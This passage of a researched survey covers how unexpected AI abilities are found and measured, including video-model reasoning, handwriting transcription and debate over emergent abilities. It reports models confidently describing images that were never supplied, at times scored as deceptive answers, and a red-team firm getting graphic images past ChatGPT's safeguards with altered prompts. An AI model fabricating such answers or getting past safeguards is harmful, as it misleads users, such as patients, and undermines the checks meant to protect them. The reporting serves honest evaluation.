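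Another objection is that some answers may come from a language model instead of the video model. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku. They found that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. This makes the objection much weaker for these three tasks but leaves it open for most of the others. *RULER-Bench* (2025), a test of whether video models follow rules, found that improving the prompts raised scores, although the models remained unreliable.

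It is harder to judge how much the training videos helped. The paper says that nobody explicitly trains video models for these tasks, except for removing noise, which is how they learn to generate video. But the web has many videos of people solving mazes or editing photographs, and the researchers do not report searching the training data for them. Veo cannot have memorised the answers to the mazes, since a program generated most of them at random and the researchers drew the rest. With the best prompt, it also did better on random patterns than on familiar shapes such as hearts and letters. So it can apply a procedure to new material, though it may well have learned the procedure from examples, as GPT-3 learned programming.

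### Right endings, wrong routes

Other researchers soon tested the claim that video models can reason. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 and five other video model versions 59 problems of 12 kinds, including geometry, charts and medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the videos from 0 to 4. Veo 3 averaged 1.45, and OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72. They conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own and mostly replay patterns from training.

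The grades are a rough measure, however, because they average five qualities, including how steady the picture looks. The model Kling scored 2.43 for steadiness and 0.01 for following the instruction, so a video could earn points without addressing the problem. Veo 3 scored only 0.54 for following the instruction. Many of the problems also came from tests for models that answer in words. If a video model fails to zoom in on the right bar of a chart, it may have misread the chart, or it may only have moved the camera badly.

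In *VIPER*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a more specific weakness. They chose 50 problems in which the steps matter, such as following a path, and checked both the last frame and the whole video.

| Model | Last frame correct | Whole video correct |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 66% | 30% |
| Sora 2 | 70% | 24% |

So in more than a third of its videos, Veo 3.1 reached the right ending by a wrong route, such as a path that the rules did not allow. On a larger set of 309 problems, it got both the result and the steps right 20.3% of the time with one attempt, and 43.2% with the best of eight. These figures depend on how many frames per second the judge, another AI model, receives. Veo 3.1 scored 28.2% when the judge received one frame every two seconds, but 15.4% when it received two frames per second.

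This criticism affects any test that scores a multi-step problem by its last frame. It doesn't apply to the Veo 3 maze results, because that test rejected illegal moves, and it matters little for tasks such as edge detection, where only the final picture counts. A later survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), cites a newer version of the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, which showed that answers can improve while the frames leading to them stay inconsistent.

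### When the model chooses its route

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model might solve a problem frame by frame, as a language model can reason step by step in text. They called this "chain-of-frames". Studies of open video models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect, suggest a different process.

These models start with random noise and remove it in a series of steps, working on the whole video at once. In training, a clean video $x_0$ is mixed with noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, where $t$ is the amount of noise, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. At any step, researchers can therefore calculate the model's current guess at the finished video:

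$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\, v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, examined these guesses while models solved mazes in which an elf has to reach a present without falling into a lake. On small mazes, the route in the blurry guess was already 93% similar to the final one after five of the 40 steps. The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the reasoning develops over the denoising steps and across all frames at once, but it places the decision somewhat later, in the middle steps. The order of the frames in the finished video is therefore a poor guide to how the model found its answer.

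Newman and colleagues also found that different starting noise led to quite different routes, but adding noise again partway through usually led back to much the same route. This would be strange if a language model had written the route into the prompt, so for these open models, at least, the route seems to come from the video model itself.

Route length was the main difficulty. Success fell sharply beyond about 12 steps, while the number of lakes hardly mattered. To get around this, the researchers used a program to compare many early guesses and completed only the most promising, which let them consider 73 candidates with the computation needed for ten complete videos. For long mazes, they also joined several videos together, using the last frame of one as the first frame of the next. This raised success on long mazes from 7% to 67%. The program contributed to these results because it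 knew where the lakes and the goal were, but it could only choose among routes that the video model generated. Generating many attempts is practical for this task because a program can identify a good one.

### Training video models to reason

If these abilities come from incidental examples, deliberate training should improve them. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) presents a million training videos covering 100 kinds of puzzle, and a test that scores answers with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. It tested models including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, and the strongest scored far below people. Training the open model Wan2.2 on the new videos improved it on both the kinds of puzzle it had trained on and kinds it had not. Scores on both levelled off well below human performance as the training data grew. Six months later, *VBVR-Pro* (2026) described the benefit of such training for other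 visual reasoning tests as limited. It suggested that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of examples, and provided 300 tasks.

In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models from scratch to show a small Rubik's Cube going through nine given turns. The camera shows only three of the six faces, so the model has to keep track of coloured stickers it cannot see. One model produced a convincing cube early in training but needed about 17 times as much computation before it first got all the visible stickers right in a sample case. A much smaller network that worked directly with the sticker colours, without producing images, learned to follow 20 turns almost perfectly. The puzzle itself is therefore easy, but solving it through video takes much more computation.

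The study also shows that early measurements can mislead. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion parameters had a lower training error than one with 70 million, but it got all the visible stickers right after only 3.7% of turns, compared with 41.0% for the small model. With more training, the large model reached 83.7%. A developer who had tested both models early would have concluded that the larger one could not do the task, and could not have learned otherwise from the training error.

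### Turning generators into vision systems

The evidence for perception is stronger, and it includes tasks at which Veo 3 failed. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that generators score badly on standard vision tests partly because their outputs don't follow the required format. If a depth map uses the wrong colours, a program cannot convert it back into distances, even if the model estimated them accurately.

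The Google researchers fine-tuned the image generator Nano Banana Pro with a small proportion of vision tasks mixed into its usual training data, and called the result Vision Banana. A user might ask it to colour every skateboard pure yellow, and a program then collects the yellow pixels. The table compares its scores with the best ones the paper lists for specialised systems, where 100 is a perfect score.

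| Task | Vision Banana | Specialised system not trained on the test's own data | Specialised system trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Outlining every object of a kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Judging distance (average of four datasets) | 92.9 | 91.8 | – |

Vision Banana had help from a small language model on the third task. Systems trained on the test's own data still perform better on the first three tasks. On ReasonSeg, another test of outlining described objects, the best of these systems scored 65.0, while Vision Banana scored 79.3 with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vision Banana, a general image generator, now matches or outperforms specialised systems that were not trained on the test's data. It also remained about as good at producing images as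 before.

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had these abilities and that fine-tuning only unlocked them. The comparison cannot fully establish this, because some of the skill may have come from worked examples of the same tasks in the fine-tuning data. The paper describes the amount of these examples only as small.

In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that much of it comes from the original training. They adapted a video generator to estimate depth, outline objects and locate parts of the body, using mostly synthetic videos of people. A version fine-tuned only on the synthetic videos of people also worked on real footage and on animals and robots, which it must have learned about during its original training. The system often matched or beat specialised ones, sometimes with 7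 to 500 times less training data. With the same fine-tuning data, it did better than models whose original training did not involve generating video.

*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tests released models without any adaptation. It notes that the Veo 3 study did not evaluate depth, though that study did show a failed attempt at a depth map. By November 2026, Cañada and Garabito had reported in *Iris-Z* that a single image generator, trained to produce pictures together with their depth, surpassed the best specialised depth models on established tests. The generator has no special layers for the task.

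The prediction that generators would become general vision systems has held up well, provided that developers train them to give answers in a usable form. The claim that they can reason has held up less well, because prompted video models can solve short visual problems but often break the rules along the way, and they fail at long ones. Most published scores are for models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

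## Abilities and failures found by users of Gemini and ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

People learned that GPT-3 could produce web pages and o3 could guess locations because users tried these tasks and posted the results. Such posts are hard to evaluate because nobody counts the failed attempts. In October 2025 the historian Mark Humphries reported that an unreleased Gemini model could read eighteenth-century handwriting almost perfectly, and that it seemed to have worked out a missing unit of weight from the prices on the page. He already had a test set, so he could follow up within weeks. In June 2026 news sites reported that ChatGPT and Gemini would "restore" photographs that did not exist, with disturbing results. The people who posted these pictures had no test set, but OpenAI and others had already measured a similar failure, in which models describe images they never received.

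### Fifty handwritten documents

Humphries and Lianne Leddy had built their test set the year before. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* (Humphries, 2025) describes it as 50 documents with about 10,000 words in total. The handwriting ranges from barely literate scrawl to formal script. Humphries and Leddy tried to avoid documents that might be in the models' training data, but could not be certain they had succeeded.

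The character and word error rates are the percentages of characters and words that a model gets wrong. The strict count marks a whole word wrong if the model puts a comma after it in place of a semicolon. A second count ignores capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents.

Google was testing the new model in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, by occasionally showing users two answers and asking which was better. Humphries sometimes had to resubmit a page 30 times or more before this happened, so he tested only five documents, which he chose for their difficulty. Google released the model as Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Humphries and Leddy then ran each of the 50 documents through it ten times and published the results in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* (2025).

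| System | Characters wrong, strict | Words wrong, strict | Characters wrong, lenient | Words wrong, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Unreleased Gemini, five documents | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.56% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
| Transkribus, a specialised system | 8% | 20% | – | – |
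| Transkribus, tuned on sample pages | about 3% | 6–8% | – | – |

The October result came from only five documents, but its error rates were close to those from the 500 transcriptions in November.

Humphries concludes that Gemini 3 has "solved" English handwriting at the level of expert humans. In an older study he cites, experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong on average, and novices 3.2%. Gemini's strict rate of 1.67% is between the two. But the typists were copying typewritten pages and would surely have made more mistakes with handwriting. The claim is plausible, but it rests on an indirect comparison because nobody gave the 50 documents to human transcribers.

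In 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling or standard capitalization. These errors are harder to notice in proofreading than typing mistakes. Humphries and Leddy found no invented text, though one reader of their report had seen Gemini skip whole lines and substitute words.

Gemini performed best at its lowest reasoning setting, where its scores were up to 75% better than at the higher settings. A tester who assumed that more reasoning always helps would have underestimated it.

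### A loaf of sugar

After the five documents, Humphries uploaded a page from the daybook of a merchant in Albany, New York, dated 1758. Earlier models had failed on account books because nothing in the surrounding text makes one quantity or price more likely than another. The new model got every number right, but in one line it added units that are not on the page. The clerk had recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, followed by the digits 145, a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model transcribed 145 as "14 lb 5 oz".

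Merchants at the time sold sugar in hard cones and charged by weight. A shilling is 12 pence, so the price is 16 pence and the total is 229 pence. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{229}{16} = 14\tfrac{5}{16}$$

There are 16 ounces in a pound, so the weight is exactly 14 pounds 5 ounces. Humphries thought the model must have done something like this calculation, which he called "emergent, implicit reasoning". Nobody had asked for it, and he did not believe Google had designed the model to do it.

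There are simpler explanations. One reader of his post thought that the gap between the 4 and the 5 was slightly wider than that between the 1 and the 4. If so, the model could have read "14 5" directly. Humphries later transcribed it that way, calling the space "somewhat ambiguous". Another reader noticed a tiny mark above the 1 that may stand for pounds. Humphries replied that the mark would suggest 1 lb 45 or 145 lb, so the model would still have needed the arithmetic to correct that reading. But given both the mark and the gap, a model that had learned from other ledgers that sugar is measured by weight could supply "lb" and "oz" without calculating anything.

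He could not repeat the result at the time. He had tried hundreds of times, but AI Studio had not offered him the new model on this page again.

### Testing the inference

*The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025) describes Humphries's tests of Gemini 3, which Google DeepMind gave him access to a few days before its release. With the original prompt, which asked for an exact transcription, the model now almost always wrote "14 5" and left out the units. At first he thought his finding had failed to replicate. But the reasoning Gemini displayed before its answer often identified the figures as pounds and ounces, and mentioned checking them against the prices. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, as Talreja and colleagues found with guesses about locations.

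He then wrote a prompt that asked for clear units of measurement, and Gemini gave the correct weight in all 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a success rate below 86% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but all 20 attempts used the same page, and the simpler explanations apply as much as before.

To rule out remembered patterns, he first edited the image to remove the unit prices and final sums, and told Gemini that the amounts were in an invented currency of "snorks", "quants" and "kales". In 11 of 20 attempts, the answer accepted this premise. In the other nine, it stated that the figures made sense only in British money. One answer included a calculation that anyone can check. It used the price of 30 gallons of rum to work out that a gallon cost 54 pence, so three quarters of a gallon should cost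 40.5 pence. The clerk had charged 41 pence.

In the best control, Leddy wrote out six new entries by hand in another invented currency with four units, leaving one figure out of each. Each model had to work out how many of each unit made up the next, then fill in the gaps. Over 25 attempts each, Gemini 3 did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Since the currency did not exist, Gemini could not have memorised the sums.

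Much of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.1 came from reading the page image more accurately. When Humphries gave GPT-5.1 the same page as text, it consistently found the values of the units and five of the six missing figures. The sixth was the weight of a loaf of sugar, which works out by division to 10.5. GPT-5.1 answered either one loaf or 10.5 loaves, although the entry recorded a single loaf, while Gemini always gave a weight. On the text version, the two models therefore differed only on one fact about how merchants sold sugar.

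These tests show that Gemini 3 can probably do the kind of inference Humphries described. They do not show that the October model did it when it added the units, since a model that can calculate a weight may still have read this one directly from the page. His larger conclusion, that Gemini uses symbols and a coherent model of the historical world, goes beyond the evidence. He acknowledges that the sample is very small and that something else may be happening inside the model.

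### What a specialist could notice

The daybook was very unlikely to be in any training data, because nobody had digitised it before Humphries photographed it himself, and the archive had catalogued it under the wrong name. He recognised that an apparent mistake was correct because he knew how sugar was sold. His own scoring method counts any departure from the page as an error, so it would have marked the added units wrong, as would an automatic handwriting benchmark. A mathematics benchmark would not have included the page.

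Others can't check scores on private documents unless the documents are published, which would also make them available as training data. The next best check is for other people to test their own documents, and several did. A documentary editor who tried Gemini 3 for *Gemini as Transcriber?* judged its handwriting recognition "really good", and *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* also confirms the results for English. A commenter on Languagehat's *AI and Handwriting Recognition* got nearly perfect results with unpublished manuscripts in other languages, except that the model made up a crossed-out word where the page had a single letter.

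Dan Cohen's newsletter Humane Ingenuity describes a similar success with a nineteenth-century letter from Cork. The blogger alix-tz objected that informal "experiments" like Cohen's and Humphries's add to hype about generative AI. This criticism is fair for a test on one letter, but less fair for a test with 500 scored transcriptions.

HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* examines how Gemini 3, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Doubao fail on newspaper clippings from the 1940s. The GDELT Project's *Gemini As Indiana Jones* reports that Gemini 3 gave wildly different results each time it was asked to play the music on a page printed in 1777, so a user who tried only once might have posted the first tune as a discovery.

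### Restoring a photograph that nobody attached

The second find began with a post on X by Kris Kashtanova, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, 2026), published by the technology site Android Authority on 8 June. The prompt told ChatGPT to restore an attached photograph, but no photograph was attached. ChatGPT produced a picture anyway, and other users who tried the prompt posted strange and often frightening results.

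Gangwar's own attempts show that the behaviour was less uniform than the posts suggested.

| Input | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | Pointed out that there was no image | Invented pictures, one too disturbing to publish |
| Blank white image | Invented strange, sometimes disgusting pictures | Returned the blank image |

Each system therefore handled one version of the request and failed on the other. ChatGPT may also have changed between Kashtanova's post and Gangwar's test.

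The wording of the prompt probably strongly influenced the results. It included an apology for the photograph's content, described it as "extremely strange", and asked for an image with no questions or explanation. The sensible response to a missing photograph is to ask for it, but the prompt ruled that out. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a Taiwanese report from the same day, also points to this instruction. The prompt revealed only that the photograph was strange, so a strange picture was a reasonable guess at what the user wanted. This partly explains the strange pictures, but does not excuse the worst of them.

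When Gangwar questioned ChatGPT afterwards, it replied that it should have said there was nothing to restore. A user would expect this answer, and it reveals little about the cause. Gangwar asked Google and OpenAI for statements but had received neither when the article appeared.

Ten days later the BBC reported a more serious version, in a story that Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had slightly altered a widely shared prompt and obtained graphic violence and sexualised images of adults from GPT-5.4, although the prompt specified neither. Mindgard first warned OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard found that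 further small changes to the prompt still got past them. The report covers only ChatGPT.

### Describing images that are not there

OpenAI had known for at least ten months that its models sometimes answered questions about missing images. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a test that used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks, including questions with the image removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them.

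The improvement did not fully last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 was initially more willing than earlier models to make up answers when images were missing, partly because it followed strict requirements in some test prompts, such as "Only output an integer", instead of pointing out the problem. The photograph prompt had a similar requirement, but for a picture instead of an integer. The users had therefore found a new form of a failure that OpenAI had already measured in text and for which it had identified one likely cause.

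Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied the failure in more detail in *Mirage*. They defined a "mirage" as a description of a nonexistent image, given without any sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and submitted them without images or further instructions. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

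Differences between the tests may explain why this result is so far from OpenAI's 9%. OpenAI used questions about charts and had trained the model on similar cases, whereas Asadi and colleagues covered subjects from medicine to art. They also ran some versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched off. Training a model to notice that a chart is missing evidently does not guarantee that it will notice when other images, such as X-rays, are missing.

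In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, which would need urgent attention. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

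### How much do the images contribute?

Asadi and colleagues also ran blind baselines on six standard benchmarks. They express the result as

$$M = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This overstates the problem because models can get some answers right by guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four possible answers, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and about 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

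The result of a blind baseline, in which a model takes a test without its images, can also depend on whether the model is told that they are missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without comment. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions. Whatever the reason, researchers who tell the model about the missing image can underestimate how much of a test it can answer from the text alone.

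A small text-only model, fine-tuned on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat all the leading multimodal models tested on held-out questions from the same benchmark. It also outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from that benchmark, the result exposes a flaw in the test but does not mean that the other models ignore X-rays.

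To fix this, they remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, this left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions by luck, so many of the removed questions may have been good ones.

### Causes and remedies

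Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) soon found similar rates in *Detect Before You Leap*. They tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found that between 57.3% and 75.0% of answers were mirages when the image did not help answer the question. They then used CLIP to check whether the image matched the question before the user saw the answer. This reduced the rate to 7.5%, although the check misjudged the type of image about one time in six.

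*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that such answers leave a recognisable trace in a model's internal activity, which could give developers another way to catch them. Models probably give these answers because their training data almost always include the image that a question is about. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that a model trained this way never learns what to do when the image is missing or wrong. Training on such cases eliminated made-up answers about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The model also began to decline some questions about good images.

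None of these studies tested image generators, so they support only part of an explanation for the June pictures. Image generators are meant to invent pictures, so inventing one in June was a mistake only because the user had asked for a repair, whereas describing an image that is not there is always a mistake.

### From a striking example to a measurement

The evidence for the two finds differs mainly in what people did before and after the first striking output.

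| | Reading handwriting | Inferring the weight | Restoring a missing photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prepared beforehand | Yes | No | No |
| Counted attempts | 500 transcriptions | 20 on the original page, 25 on an invented one | None published |
| Controls | Other models on the same documents | Invented currencies, a text version | A blank image, tried informally |
| Repetition by others | Several informal tests | None published | Many users, without a count |

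The 50 documents existed before the model did, so Humphries could not choose them to favor it. He noticed the sugar entry because it was remarkable, and he designed the later tests around it. The photographs were the most heavily selected. If 10,000 people try a prompt and 1% get a horrifying picture, there are 100 horrifying pictures to share, and few people post the other 9,900.

A fairer test of the photograph prompt would be easy to run. It would compare sending no attachment with sending a blank one, and the original wording with a version that does not call the photograph strange, perhaps 100 times each. This would show how often the models invent a picture and how much the wording affects what they say is in it.

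It takes less evidence to show a failure than an ability. Gemini could have got one weight right by luck, so Humphries had to show that it would do so again. A single graphic picture proves that a model can produce it and that the safeguards failed to block it. OpenAI could reasonably act on Mindgard's examples without knowing how common they were, but it would need to measure how often the model produced such pictures to tell whether its new safeguards had worked.

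## Why such abilities are hard to predict, and attempts to predict or search for them

Developers can fail to foresee an ability for different reasons. A test score may stay near zero in small models and then jump in larger ones. A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. For example, GPT-4V was much better at pointing to objects once someone had numbered them. Or nobody may have written a test for the ability, as with GPT-3's ability to write web pages. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the remedies so far are partial.

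### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer consists of $L$ tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

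The table shows what happens to answers of ten tokens when $p$ rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers starts near zero and later rises from 11% to 60% in a single step. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

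The argument also needs $p$ to rise smoothly as models grow. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, usually falls smoothly with its number of parameters $N$. If the fall follows a power law, then

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $\alpha$ is negative, so that $p$ approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that the errors within an answer are not really independent.

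"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored. It used publicly available models from the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

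The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition look less sudden. Its accuracy rose from under 1% in the small versions to 8% in the middle one and 80% in the largest. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a single digit right rose from below 22% to 43% and then 93%. That is still a big improvement, but part of it had already happened by the middle version.

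Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Jason Wei, first author of the paper that defined emergence with scale, had listed the abilities that seemed to emerge there. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. For one family of models, Google's LaMDA, the researchers could rescore multiple-choice tasks using the probability the model gave each option, and the jumps they had identified disappeared.

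### Producing a jump in vision networks

If scoring can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues chose vision networks for this because they knew of no abrupt changes in what such networks could do. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then replaced it with a score that counts only good reconstructions:

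$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 < \tau\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, and the bracket is 1 if the error is below the cutoff $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size.

In another experiment, networks that identified handwritten characters improved steadily when each character was scored separately, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a whole sequence had to be right. The same thing happened in a further experiment with handwritten digits and a different type of network.

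The researchers had trained all these networks for the tasks they were doing, so the experiments concern emergence with scale, not emergence without training. They show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim in their paper that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), predicting that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support a claim that strong, because each smooth curve came from a task that researchers already had and from already-trained models.

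### What the critics replied

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei objected that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 does not help them. A smoother measure would still be valuable if it predicted the all-or-nothing score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Wei's earlier work, loss improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

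In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the analogy of an athlete in training who jumps a little higher every week, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. Height is the better measure for forecasting if forecasters know where the hurdle is. In many real tasks, especially those that take a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows in advance which steps a model must get right. Similarly, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine for *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the Stanford researchers had not explained how to tell beforehand which measures would show a jump.

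These replies accept most of the metric argument but dispute its practical consequence. In the ten-token example, a developer who had measured $p$ in several small models could extend the trend to estimate a larger model's accuracy fairly well. This works for arithmetic because the tokens of the right answer are known, but it would be much harder for a task such as writing a working web page, which has countless right answers.

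Other researchers have found jumps that persist under scoring that gives partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw a jump on two standard tests when they scored models by the probability of the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, whether or not the measure gives partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported cases.

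Lee and colleagues trained a projector to connect a vision encoder to various language models. In every run with a Qwen3 model, the training loss levelled off and then fell sharply, which they had not anticipated. Loss measures partial improvement, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have caused the sudden drop. Their runs with language models that use only part of their network for each token showed no such plateau, but the training setups also differed.

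Much of this evidence concerns sudden changes during a single model's training, whereas Wei's definition compares models of different sizes. Du and colleagues' loss threshold connects the two, because larger models reach a given loss sooner.

Chance also seems to affect when a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes language models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They acquired the same ability abruptly but at different times, and only after learning a particular pattern of passing information between tokens. When the researchers copied this pattern into an earlier version of the model, the ability appeared there too. Larger models learned such patterns earlier and more often. If the same holds for commercial models, a developer could train the same design twice and find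 an ability in only one of the two models.

### When CLIP learns to read

Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in vision networks because they knew of none. Two years later, *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reported one that arose on its own. The researchers trained models of the same type as CLIP and saved 32 versions at regular intervals during each run.

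The test has 3,000 captions. For each, an image generator produced an ordinary picture of the scene and a picture with the caption written on it. To test reading, the researchers gave a model the second picture and checked whether it ranked the matching text first, which a model that cannot read would almost never do.

The models' ability to recognise objects improved steadily from the start of training. Their ability to read stayed near chance until they had seen about 200 million training examples, then rose abruptly. This happened at about the same point in three runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples. In 114 public models of the same type, which other teams had trained on different data, reading also appeared once a model could correctly classify about 40% of the photographs in ImageNet.

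The reading score is all-or-nothing, since an answer counts only if the model ranks the correct text first. But ImageNet accuracy is also all-or-nothing, and it rose steadily in the same models. The scoring rule may have made the jump in the reading score sharper, but it cannot explain why reading improved so differently from object recognition.

Jaeyoo Park and colleagues suggest that training favours learning the general content of a picture first, because that does more to tell captions apart, and letters only later. Web pictures often have their own captions written on them, so the training data contained plenty of examples of written text, and reading it helped the models match such pictures to their captions throughout training.

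The ability to match a picture of a written caption, such as "person standing in the library", to an ordinary picture of the same scene came later still. The smaller models succeeded in only about 10% of cases even after more than a billion examples, and a larger model in about 20%. Yet the smaller models could match over 70% of the written captions to the same words as text, so much of the reading may have been matching letter shapes, with little grasp of what the words refer to.

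A developer who tested one of these models after 150 million examples would have concluded that it could not read. The link with ImageNet accuracy could serve as a warning that the ability is close, but researchers could find that link only after many models had learned to read.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Even a well-designed, well-timed test can miss an ability if the prompt does not bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this with image generators small enough to examine throughout training. They trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which none of the training pictures showed. To produce one, a generator has to treat colour and size as separate properties that it can combine freely.

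At first the generators produced something close to one of the kinds they had seen. The researchers asked for the small blue circle in three ways:

1. They gave the ordinary prompt, which consists of numbers for the colour and size.
2. They exaggerated the colour, for instance by asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data.
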